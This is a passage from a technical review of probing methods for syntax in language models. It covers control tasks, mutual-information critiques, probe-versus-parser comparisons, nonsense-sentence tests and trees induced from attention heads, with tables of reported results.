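| Vectors for isolated words | 80.9 | 175 |
| Untrained network, layer 1 | 90.3 | 106 |
| Trained ELMo, layer 1 | 94.0 | 74 |

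The untrained network accounts for 72% of the improvement in accuracy over isolated words and 68% of the reduction in bits, so much of what the probe gains from context does not require a trained network.

Voita and Titov's method still depends on the choice of probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the code length of a probe's weights depends on assumptions about which weights are likely, and that researchers could pick these assumptions to favour one probe over another. The online code doesn't encode the weights, but it still requires researchers to choose a type of probe and a way of training it. The objection is less serious in practice because Voita and Titov's two codes agree and give stable results across probe designs.

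### The argument that there is nothing to find

Pimentel and colleagues reject the aim behind both remedies. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a syntactic label *T* and a hidden state *R*, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the hidden state is known.

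Suppose a word has four equally likely relations to the word it depends on, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. If the sentence settles which relation is correct, it contains 2 bits of information about the relation. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and computation can't add information about the relation, a result called the data-processing inequality. So the hidden states contain at most 2 bits. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so we know without using a probe that they contain exactly 2 bits.

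The same reasoning applies to an untrained network, as long as it also gives every sentence different hidden states. Mutual information therefore can't show what BERT has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about the language, not the model, and that probing should instead focus on how easily a probe can extract the syntax. They leave it to others to define "easily". In the meantime, they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information.

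They did find a use for such estimates, which is to measure how much context helps. Their "gain" compares BERT's hidden state with a control function *c* that strips away the context and leaves only a vector for the word itself:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

For English, with multilingual BERT and word vectors from a system called fastText, the estimates in bits were:

| | Part of speech | Dependency label |
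|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty at the start | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| Left after seeing the fastText vector | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Left after seeing BERT's hidden state | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Gain from context | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |

Among the 11 languages tested, BERT's gain over fastText for dependency labels was largest in English and smallest in Turkish, at 1.2%. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. A negative gain is impossible in theory, so the negative estimates must come from probes that had too little data to extract the information that was there. The study therefore ended up measuring ease of extraction, which it had set out to ignore.

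Pimentel and colleagues infer that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline. But their percentages understate BERT's contribution, because they are shares of the initial uncertainty, and the word alone removes most of that. BERT removes more than half of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty that fastText leaves about English dependency labels. The task is also easy, because the probe is given the two words that are linked.

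*Pareto Probing*, which shares several authors with that paper, makes this second point too. Looking up each word's most common tag gives 86% accuracy on English parts of speech, so tagging can't reveal much about context. The paper recommends full dependency parsing as the test. It also recommends plotting the best accuracy at each level of complexity, because judging by accuracy or simplicity alone gives absurd results. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is often one that only identifies each word. On English parsing, the area under this curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, a much clearer difference. On Marathi, which has a very small treebank, BERT scored slightly lower than fastText, with 0.25 against 0.27.

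*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed, in theory and by experiment, that two kinds of control, randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states, are equivalent for choosing a probe.

### The case for simple probes

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes probing meaningless. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but a reader without the key can use only the readable version. Mutual information is the same for both because it allows unlimited work in extracting the answer. The paper instead uses "usable information", which counts only what a chosen family of functions, such as linear ones, can extract. A network can increase usable information by doing part of the extraction, even though it can't increase mutual information.

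On this view, the choice of a linear probe is a hypothesis about how the model stores syntax. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, compare probing to decoding in neuroscience. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects. If a linear probe is enough, the model must have done most of the processing before the probe is applied. Finding a simple pattern inside a highly non-linear network is also more surprising than finding a complicated one.

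Another common defence of linear probes is that the next layer of the network could easily read the same information. Ivanova and colleagues think this argument often fails, because most transformations between layers are non-linear. They add that nobody has shown systematically that simpler probes are better at finding information the model uses. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that constraints in the architecture explain why linear methods succeed so often. That would make linear probes a more natural choice, but a feature that is easy to read could still have no effect on the model's output.

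Hewitt and colleagues also offer a practical improvement on subtracting the score for isolated words from the score for hidden states. They give one probe both inputs and compare it with a probe that has only the isolated words. This measures what the hidden state adds, without a deduction for information it has lost but the isolated word still provides. Subtraction gave 0.99 bits of usable information about dependency labels for ELMo's first layer and 0.81 for its second. The new method gave 1.00 and 0.87. Part of the second layer's apparent loss of syntax was therefore a loss of word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected for parts of speech.

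Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, surveys the dispute and finds that researchers often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. He thinks it is hard to defend absolute claims about how good a representation is, but that better controls support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than another. Even relative claims need care, because a ranking that holds across probes can reverse when the probes are scored by selectivity instead of accuracy. He recommends control tasks for properties of single words, a measure of complexity for judging how easy a property is to extract, and an intervention for testing whether a model uses it.

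### A probe and a parser on the same vectors

If a probe is just a small model trained to predict trees, it is unclear why it should differ from a small parser. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the two on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. Both models had the same matrix *B* and the same distance formula, so they had equal capacity. They differed only in their training loss.

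The structural probe's loss compares the predicted distance with the true one for every pair of words. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* trained the parser with a standard loss that compares whole trees:

loss = total predicted length of the true links − total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree

Suppose again that the model places "bark" 1.4 away from "dogs" and 1.2 away from "cat", with all other distances correct. The true tree is 5.4 long in total. The minimum spanning tree, which wrongly links "bark" to "cat", is 5.2 long, so the loss is 0.2. Training can reduce this loss only by changing the lengths of the links that the two trees don't share. The structural probe, by contrast, is trained on all 15 pairs, including words that are far apart in the tree.

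The parser doesn't need correct distances, however. If it placed every linked pair at distance 1 and every other pair at distance 2, the spanning tree for this sentence would be perfect and the UUAS would be 100%. But "bark" would be equally far from "cat" and "near", which are actually two and three links away. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances over the 15 pairs would be only 0.87.

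The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points, but the structural probe had the higher rank correlation in all nine. When the researchers turned each set of predictions into a tree and recalculated the distances by counting the links between words, the difference in correlation shrank to an average of 0.0006 in the parser's favour.

A structural probe's UUAS can understate how much syntax a linear map can recover. In English, a probe trained with a different loss recovered considerably more syntax from the same vectors with the same number of parameters. If researchers probe two models in different ways, a gap of a few points between them could easily come from the probes.

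One reviewer objected that building the tree into the loss makes it impossible to tell whether the probe discovered trees by itself. The paper replies that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. That answers the objection, but the structural probe still tests something the parser doesn't. Its high rank correlation is evidence that distances between hidden states reflect distances across the whole tree, whereas the parser could succeed if those distances only separated linked words from unlinked ones. The structural probe therefore has an advantage over the parser for testing that geometric hypothesis, but not for extracting trees.

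### Newer controls

Recent work has made the comparison with untrained networks more rigorous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes running the same probe on many copies of a network with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

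If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. One experiment used this test for part-of-speech probes on BERT-base, with 100 random versions of the network. BERT's advantage looked large compared with guessing the most common tag, but it shrank considerably compared with the random networks, and only the middle layers were still significantly better. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and is still present after a random network processes them. The experiment used only 500 sentences and did not test parse trees, for which the gap between trained and untrained networks has been larger.

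Researchers also still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the answer to overly powerful probes. Some researchers adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) uses a control probe that recovers word information without context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's reasoning leads to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

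A similar control for dependency trees would shuffle the links among pairs of words that are equally far apart in the sentence. Many real links join neighbouring words, so a probe can guess some of them from distance alone, and Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't test for this shortcut. Researchers can also keep the labels and change the sentences, for instance by replacing real words with nonsense, so that the probe can no longer rely on knowing which words usually go together.

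## Where the recovered trees go wrong

A good average UUAS can hide consistent errors on particular links, such as the one between subject and verb, so some researchers have built test sentences that vary one factor at a time. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 80,000 of them. They first trained probes on almost 12,000 sentences of English web text from Universal Dependencies, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They tested both the structural probe and the polar probe, which also identifies the type and direction of each link. Without training the probes any further, they then checked whether the predicted trees linked verbs to their subjects in four kinds of sentence:

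| Kind | Example | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Verb further from its subject, no new nouns |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Verb further from its subject, more attractors |
| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Outer verbs further from their subjects, inner clauses deeper in the tree |
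| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Later clauses deeper, each verb still next to its subject |

### Distance, depth and a nearby noun

When adverbs put a distance of three words between subject and verb, accuracy in linking the two fell by about 40 percentage points, even though these sentences have no other noun that the verb could attach to. In ordinary web text, accuracy also fell as distance and depth in the tree increased. At a depth of ten, the trained probes did no better than raw hidden states.

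Long links are often also deep, and the nested sentences help separate the two factors. In right-branching sentences, where the subject is always next to its verb, accuracy still declined with depth, though it recovered somewhat in the last clause. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost pair ("fox protects") is the deepest but also the closest together, and the probes found it more easily than the outer pairs. Distance therefore seems to matter more than depth. However, success on the innermost pair is weak evidence of syntax, because raw hidden states did just as well.

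Vigneaux and colleagues confirm the effect of distance but show that it varies with the grammatical relation. They modelled the share of links that a probe recovers as

share recovered = *a* + *b* ln δ

where δ is the distance in words and *a* and *b* differ for each relation. The formula fits negation and auxiliary verbs almost perfectly. It fits poorly for clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies". A second factor is how varied the words are that a relation attaches to. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this with a form of entropy that counts words with similar vectors as nearly the same word, and found that probes do worse when the variety is greater. Distance and variety together predict most of the differences between relations. None of these results held for a version of RoBERTa (a successor of BERT) trained on sentences with their words in shuffled order, so the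 patterns don't come merely from which words tend to occur together.

In the most damaging result, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe got more trees wrong than right for sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tended to link the verb to both nouns, which in the running example means linking "bark" to "cat" as well as to "dogs". Because a tree can't contain a loop, it must then leave out the true link between "dogs" and "cat". The probe often missed the link between the preposition and its noun as well. Such a tree can still include the correct subject link, so accuracy on that link alone understates the problem. BERT-large made this mistake less often than the two next-word models.

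The probe also made more errors when both nouns were singular or both were plural, as in "The dogs near the cats bark", than when they differed in number and the verb's form could show which one was the subject. Verbs in the wrong form led to more errors as well. The Stanford NLP Group's four published sentences had suggested that probes hardly depend on number agreement, but this much larger test indicates that they depend on it somewhat.

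Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance to human errors superficial. People also make more mistakes when another noun comes between subject and verb, but one prepositional phrase doesn't normally make them misparse a sentence. The researchers also stress that the probes recovered syntax far better overall than raw hidden states or a baseline given only the words' positions.

### Sentences that make no sense

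Meaning can help a probe as well. In "The dogs near the cabinet bark", anyone who knows that dogs bark and cabinets don't can pick out the subject without any grammar. Linguists have long separated syntax from meaning with sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. If a probe relies only on syntax, it should do as well on such sentences as on ordinary ones.

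*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tests this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Maudslay and Cotterell took test sentences from the English web treebank and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that look English. Each had the right grammatical ending, so the correct tree stayed the same. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on normal sentences, then compared the probes' scores on the original and altered test sentences.

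They used the structural probe and the version from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, which has the same distance formula but is trained with a parser's loss. With the parser's loss, UUAS was an average of 15.4 points lower across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fastText word vectors combined with position information.

The structural probe, scored by the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, started with a much smaller lead. The strongest simple baseline was a "majority" tree, which consists of the most common links in training sentences of the same length, regardless of the words. BERT's lead over this tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

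A tree built without looking at the words can come so close partly because five words allow only 125 trees without directions or labels, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels that Maudslay and Cotterell count raises the number to just over a billion.

Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes learned from normal text, where meaning is a useful clue, and might have relied on it less if trained on nonsense. The researchers didn't have enough invented words to try this. Replacing real words with invented ones also removes information that is arguably syntactic. English speakers know that "devour" needs an object and "sleep" doesn't, but nobody knows whether an invented verb needs one.

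Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* by using real words. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to the word it depends on, and the same kinds of dependents. For example, a verb with an object could be replaced only by another verb that takes one. Extra rules for each language corrected details such as "a" before a vowel.

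They then trained the labelled probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues on normal text and tested it on both versions. The models were multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual next-word model. The scores below are LAS:

| Language | mBERT, normal text (%) | Drop on nonsense (points) | mGPT, normal text (%) | Drop on nonsense (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
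| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

The probes keep most of their accuracy on nonsense sentences, where every probe scored at least 15.9 points above baselines that used isolated words or models with random weights. The drops in accuracy may be overestimates, because some of the nonsense was ungrammatical. In a small check, annotators rejected 19% of the English sentences and 27.5% of the German ones. They rejected far more from an older method that matched words without regard to their dependents. When Arps and colleagues ignored the syntactic context and matched only parts of speech, the probes did worse. Some of the apparent effect of meaning in earlier tests may therefore have come from words in places where the grammar doesn't allow them.

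### Why predictability matters so little

Nonsense lowers a probe's score, yet Diego-Simón and colleagues found that it hardly matters how predictable a word is. They measured a word's surprisal,

surprisal = −log *p*(word | preceding words)

and compared the probes' accuracy on links with more and less surprising words. In web text there was little or no difference. In the sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the verb was more surprising and fell slightly when the subject was.

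The two findings are compatible because a sentence can contain a surprising word and still make sense. In "My dentist keeps a llama", the last word is hard to predict, but a person can still keep one. The model has also read the word by the time it computes the hidden state. Arps and colleagues replaced all the content words at once, so the linked words often no longer fit each other. Maudslay and Cotterell went further and used words the models had never learned, which probably explains part of their larger drop.

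The sizes of the effects also roughly support the prediction by Diego-Simón and colleagues that probes should be more accurate on nonsense sentences than on long or deep links. For English, replacing the content words with other real ones lowered mBERT's share of correct links by 3.8 points, far less than the 40-point drop at a distance of three words in the adverb sentences. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and counted different links.

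Meaning might still matter most where word distance is misleading. The nouns in the generated sentences are all people or animals, as in "some neighbours by some boys rest", and either group could be resting. In ordinary text, meaning often rules out the nearer noun as the subject. The lack of this clue could be one reason a single prepositional phrase caused so many errors, though nobody has tested this by using a nearer noun that doesn't suit the verb.

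### The probe, the geometry or the model

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the failures. One is the probe's training data. Links in the web treebank are heavily skewed towards neighbouring words, so a probe can reduce its loss by placing neighbours close together whether or not they are linked. There is some evidence for this explanation, because the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as the distance between linked words grew. Both probes used the same hidden states, so at least part of the decline must come from the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues leave a direct test, training on sentences with more long and deep links, to future work.

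The model may also encode syntax in a form that no linear map can fully recover. Coenen and colleagues proved that a linear probe could succeed in principle, but not that a model arranges its hidden states in the way this would require. The RBF probe's better scores don't settle the question either.

Finally, the model itself may not encode some links. In a next-word model such as Llama 2, only the vector for "bark" can reflect which noun is its subject, by lying close to "dogs" and away from "cat". BERT can adjust all three vectors, which would explain why BERT-large made fewer of these errors. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest another difficulty. The attention heads that track syntax mostly attend from a word to the one it depends on, and this may be harder when the possible targets have very different vectors.

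Despite these results, Llama 2 may still encode which word is the subject in a form that doesn't appear as distance. Experiments that alter the circuits responsible for agreement are a better way to find out.

### Whether the treebank is the right standard

Some of the errors might arise because the model and the annotation follow different conventions. In the running example, linking each word to the next gives a UUAS of 40% under Universal Dependencies (UD) but 60% under a rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), where the link between "dogs" and "near" is correct.

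*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* compares UD and SUD in 13 languages, using structural probes on multilingual BERT and on versions of ELMo for each language. UD scored higher on average. For BERT, its lead was 3 points in UAS at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. The lead was more than 10 points at the best layers in Italian and Japanese, but SUD scored higher in several layers for Basque, Turkish and, to some extent, Finnish.

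The likely reason is the shape of the trees. SUD makes prepositions and auxiliaries into intermediate steps, so its trees are taller. The longest path from the root averages 5.9 links, compared with 4.2 in UD. UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees grew more under SUD (a correlation of 0.82). Full parsers built on BERT did almost equally well on both schemes (89.6% and 89.9%), so taller trees were not harder to learn in general. Since probes do worse on deep trees, the preference for UD may reflect this weakness more than how the model analyses sentences.

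A different scheme can't excuse the errors on prepositional phrases. Both schemes link "bark" to "dogs" and not to "cat".

Another possibility is that the models encode distinctions that dependency trees leave out. Generative syntax, the tradition Chomsky founded, uses larger trees with silent elements. "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him" have identical dependency trees. In generative syntax, though, "wanted" takes a complete clause with its own silent subject, whereas "seemed" takes a smaller clause in which "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy". Linguists call verbs like "want" control verbs and verbs like "seem" raising verbs.

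Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 33,120 such sentences and ran ordinary structural probes on eight models, including BERT, GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. If the hidden states reflect the extra structure, the probe should place the subject further from the words of the second clause after "wanted". It did:

| Word pair | Distance in the dependency tree | Predicted, control ("wanted") | Predicted, raising ("seemed") |
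|---|---|---|---|
| they–annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they–to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they–him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy–him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last pair is a control, because the extra structure doesn't come between its two words. These averages leave out the 12% of cases in which the probe got the relevant links wrong.

The result for "to" doesn't fit the theory well. The extra structure lies above "to", so it should affect that word as much as it affects "annoy", but the difference for "to" was significant in only two of the eight models. Meaning could also explain the results. The people in the first sentence want something, while in the second "they" has a role only in the annoying, which could draw "they" closer to "annoy". This would also explain why "to" was less affected, since it has almost no meaning of its own. Kennedy acknowledges the possibility but replies that syntax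 and semantics are too closely connected to separate completely.

### Phases in 13 newer models

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested another idea from generative grammar, the phase. A phase is a part of a sentence that the grammar completes as a unit and then closes to most further operations. They compared questions in which the subject and verb of the second clause are always one link apart in the dependency tree, and measured the distance a structural probe predicts between the two words. They tested 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families.

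| Question | Subject and verb | Words apart | Change in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him–eat | 1 | (baseline) |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him–eat | 2 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| What did she think he ate? | he–ate | 1 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

The ranges span the models' medians, each taken over the layers with a significant effect. In most layers of each of the 13 models, the pair was further apart than in the baseline after "expect" and closer together after "think". The extra "to" could explain the increase but not the decrease. A rule that more structure means more distance couldn't explain the decrease either, because the third question has the most structure.

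Chen and Chin's explanation is that "he" and "ate" belong to the same clause-level phase, while in the second question a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" and no larger phase in that clause contains both. This explanation works only if words in the same phase have more similar hidden states, an assumption that is not part of phase theory, and if this effect outweighs the phase boundary that also separates "he" from "ate".

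A simpler explanation is that "he" has the form of a subject and "ate" is in the past tense, whereas "him" looks like an object. The main verb could matter too, so Chen and Chin repeated the comparison with "expect" in both questions ("What did she expect he ate?"). The distance was again larger with "him to eat" in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But in four models the median for "he ate" was now slightly above the baseline instead of below it, so the extra "to" is again a possible explanation for the difference in those models.

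They also tried activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one sentence with the corresponding one from another. For example, they ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced its early hidden state for "expect" with one for "think". The question's words stayed the same, so any change in the later distances had to come from the main verb. The theory predicts this patch brings "him" and "eat" closer together and pushes "what" and "him" apart, and the opposite patch does the reverse.

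All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. In three others, only one of the two patches moved both pairs in the predicted directions, and in the remaining two, neither did. Most of the changes were between 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping two verbs of the same class had smaller effects. Chen and Chin have no explanation for the exceptions.

The patch is strong evidence that the main verb influences how these models represent the following clause, but it is weaker evidence for phases because "think" and "expect" differ in meaning as well as in the clauses they take. The comparison between two questions with "expect" keeps the verb constant but not the extra "to", and neither experiment controls for both. Chen and Chin also measured only the distances between hidden states, so their results don't show whether the models use the distinction to predict words.

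## Trees drawn from models without a trained probe, and their use in downstream tasks

A probe trained on a treebank can learn the treebank's conventions along with whatever the model encodes. Several methods avoid this by computing trees, called induced trees, directly from a model's attention weights or hidden states, without training on annotated sentences. These methods still depend partly on treebanks, because researchers often use annotated sentences to choose the best layer or attention head, and some methods take the root of each tree from the treebank.

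Induced trees have to beat trivial ones, and in English the right-branching tree is hard to beat. As a constituency tree, it splits off the first word, then the first word of what remains, and so on. For "They saw the dogs near the cat", this gives

(They (saw (the (dogs (near (the cat))))))

which is exactly the grouping in Jurafsky and Martin's grammar. English tends to put long phrases late, so the rule often works. It fails on "The dogs near the cat bark", where it produces "cat bark", "the cat bark" and two longer groups, none of which is a phrase. The equivalent dependency tree makes every word depend on the next one. Its UUAS is the same as that of linking neighbouring words.

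### Reading links off attention heads

The simplest method assumes that an attention head follows syntax if each word attends most to a word it is linked to. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested this for all 144 attention heads of BERT-base on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. For each syntactic relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

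| Relation | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations, one attention head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 attention heads for each relation can raise the scores somewhat by chance, but not enough to explain leads of 40 points. Some heads clearly specialise in particular relations, but none of them does well across the whole tree.

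One reason is that a specialised attention head contributes little when its relation is absent. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, a marker that BERT adds at the end of a text. Clark and colleagues found that from about the fifth layer on, changing the attention to this marker hardly affects BERT's output, and they suggest that heads attend to it when their relation is absent.

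Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also built complete trees. They tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on PUD, a set of 1,000 English sentences from news and Wikipedia annotated in Universal Dependencies. For each attention head, they computed the maximum spanning tree, the one with the greatest total attention. These trees were only slightly better than those of a right-branching baseline, even though the method used the correct root from the treebank and the baseline did not. Individual attention heads again did much better on single relations, scoring 86.4% on objects against 40.5% for a fixed rule.

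Further training can change which relations an attention head picks out. Training BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another raised its best score for adverbial clauses from 26.6% to 34.5%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on shorter links. Training it to classify whether sentences are grammatical made little difference.

More recent studies adapt the method to next-word models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) chooses the best attention head for each relation and averages these heads' scores, weighting each by how common its relation is. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to links that involve function words. The links counted in such a score come from different heads and need not form a tree. Choosing the heads also requires annotated sentences.

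### Perturbed Masking, step by step

An attention weight doesn't show how much one word affects the model's prediction of another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure that effect by hiding words. To find the impact of "dogs" on "bark", they first hide "bark", give BERT "The dogs near the cat ___", and record the hidden state at the blank. They then hide "dogs" as well ("The ___ near the cat ___") and record the hidden state at the last position again. If it has moved a long way, BERT was relying heavily on "dogs" to fill the blank. In general, the impact of word *j* on word *i* is

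f(i, j) = ‖H(x without i)ᵢ − H(x without i and j)ᵢ‖

where *x* is the sentence and H(…)ᵢ is the hidden state at position *i*. Hiding "bark" in both versions matters because its hidden state would otherwise mostly reflect the word itself.

The procedure covers every ordered pair of words, since "dogs" may affect "bark" more than "bark" affects "dogs". A six-word sentence has 30 ordered pairs and requires 21 versions of the sentence, six with one blank and 15 with two. Each version with two blanks gives a hidden state for both words, so it covers both orders of the pair. If BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the procedure hides all the pieces together.

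The last step turns these numbers into a tree, on the assumption that a word has a large impact on the words that depend on it. Suppose the impacts for "The dogs bark" are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Hidden word | Impact of "The" | Impact of "dogs" | Impact of "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 5 | 2 |
| dogs | 3 | – | 4 |
| bark | 1 | 6 | – |

With "bark" as the root, there are three possible trees. The total is 5 + 4 = 9 if "The" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" on "bark", 6 if both other words depend on "bark", and 5 if "dogs" depends on "The" and "The" on "bark". The first tree has the highest total, and it is correct. The impacts on "bark" are not counted because the root depends on nothing. For longer sentences, Eisner's algorithm, a standard parsing method, finds the tree with the highest total among those without crossing links.

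On PUD, the induced trees had a UAS of 41.7%, compared with 35.0% for a baseline that makes each word depend on the next and 10.2% for the same method applied to a BERT with random weights. Training therefore matters a great deal, but the lead over the baseline is modest. The lead disappeared with an algorithm that allows crossing links, which scored 33.2%. English sentences rarely have crossing links, so banning them builds some knowledge of English syntax into the method.

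Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to constituency trees, splitting a sentence so that words strongly affect other words in the same part and weakly affect those across the split. They also hid whole spans of text to find links between the parts of a scientific abstract. The resulting trees had a UAS of about 34%, below the 41.5% from linking each part to the previous one.

Reviewers found the results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues reply that BERT may have developed a "natural" syntax of its own, which need not match the one linguists designed, and that their scores are a lower bound on how well BERT can parse without supervision. The lower bound claim is reasonable, but the natural syntax claim needs other evidence, since agreement with a treebank would also be low if the impacts didn't reflect syntax at all.

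### Splitting sentences where neighbours differ most

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* that words in the same phrase often attend to similar words. So they measure the difference between each pair of neighbouring words, using either attention weights or hidden states. They then split the sentence at the largest difference and repeat this within each part. If the five differences in "The dogs near the cat bark" are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, the first split separates "bark" from the rest. The next three splits separate "The", "dogs" and "near" in turn, which leaves "the cat" and gives the correct tree.

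They compared eight versions of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, using annotated sentences to choose the layer, attention head and measure of difference for each model. XLNet is a transformer that learns to predict words in many orders. The table below compares its trees and those from the other methods with trivial trees. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are in the treebank with the share of treebank phrases that the method finds.

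| Method | Test sentences | Measure | Induced tree (%) | Trivial tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head, BERT-base | Penn Treebank | UAS | 34.5 | 26.3 |
| Perturbed Masking, BERT-base | PUD | UAS | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| Perturbed Masking, BERT-base | PUD | UUAS | 52.1 | 39.9 |
| Perturbed Masking, BERT-base | Penn Treebank | F1 | 41.2 | 39.8 |
| Neighbour differences, BERT-base | Penn Treebank | F1 | 32.4 | 39.4 |
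| Neighbour differences, XLNet-base | Penn Treebank | F1 | 40.1 | 39.4 |

The largest lead is 12 points, on PUD, measured by UUAS, which ignores the direction of links. For constituency trees, the largest lead is under 2 points, and the trees that Kim and colleagues' method draws from BERT-base score worse than the trivial tree.

XLNet's trees have an F1 close to the right-branching baseline's, but the two tend to get different kinds of phrase right. XLNet's trees contained 56% of the noun phrases and 68% of the adverb phrases in the treebank, compared with 24% and 38% for right-branching trees, so XLNet's distances provide information that the baseline lacks. However, XLNet's trees contained only 26% of the verb phrases, compared with 71% for right-branching trees. Verb phrases in English usually run to the end of the clause, so right-branching trees get many of them right automatically.

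Kim and colleagues combined the two by adding a bias to the differences. For *m* gaps between words, they increased the difference at gap *i* by

1.5 × average difference × (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

so early gaps become larger and the tree leans to the right. This raised XLNet's F1 to 48.3%, well above what either the model or a right-branching tree achieved alone. It can also damage a good tree. In the example above, the bias raises the first two differences to 1.19 and 0.92, above the 0.9 between "cat" and "bark". The tree then splits off "The" and "dogs" first, and the subject is no longer a phrase.

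A trained probe recovers much more of the tree from the same model. When Kim and colleagues replaced the fixed measure of difference with a linear one trained on the treebank, XLNet's best layer reached an F1 of 65.1%, compared with 41.2% for a network with random weights. So a low score for a tree drawn without a trained probe is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Methods that favour right-branching trees

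Kim and colleagues added their bias openly, but other methods have one built in. In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) examined an algorithm that several earlier studies had used to extract trees from recurrent networks. The algorithm scores each word, rather than each gap between words, and splits the sentence just before the highest-scoring word. That word then begins the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next step has to split it off by itself.

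Some trees are therefore impossible. For "some trees grow branches leftwards", the correct tree is

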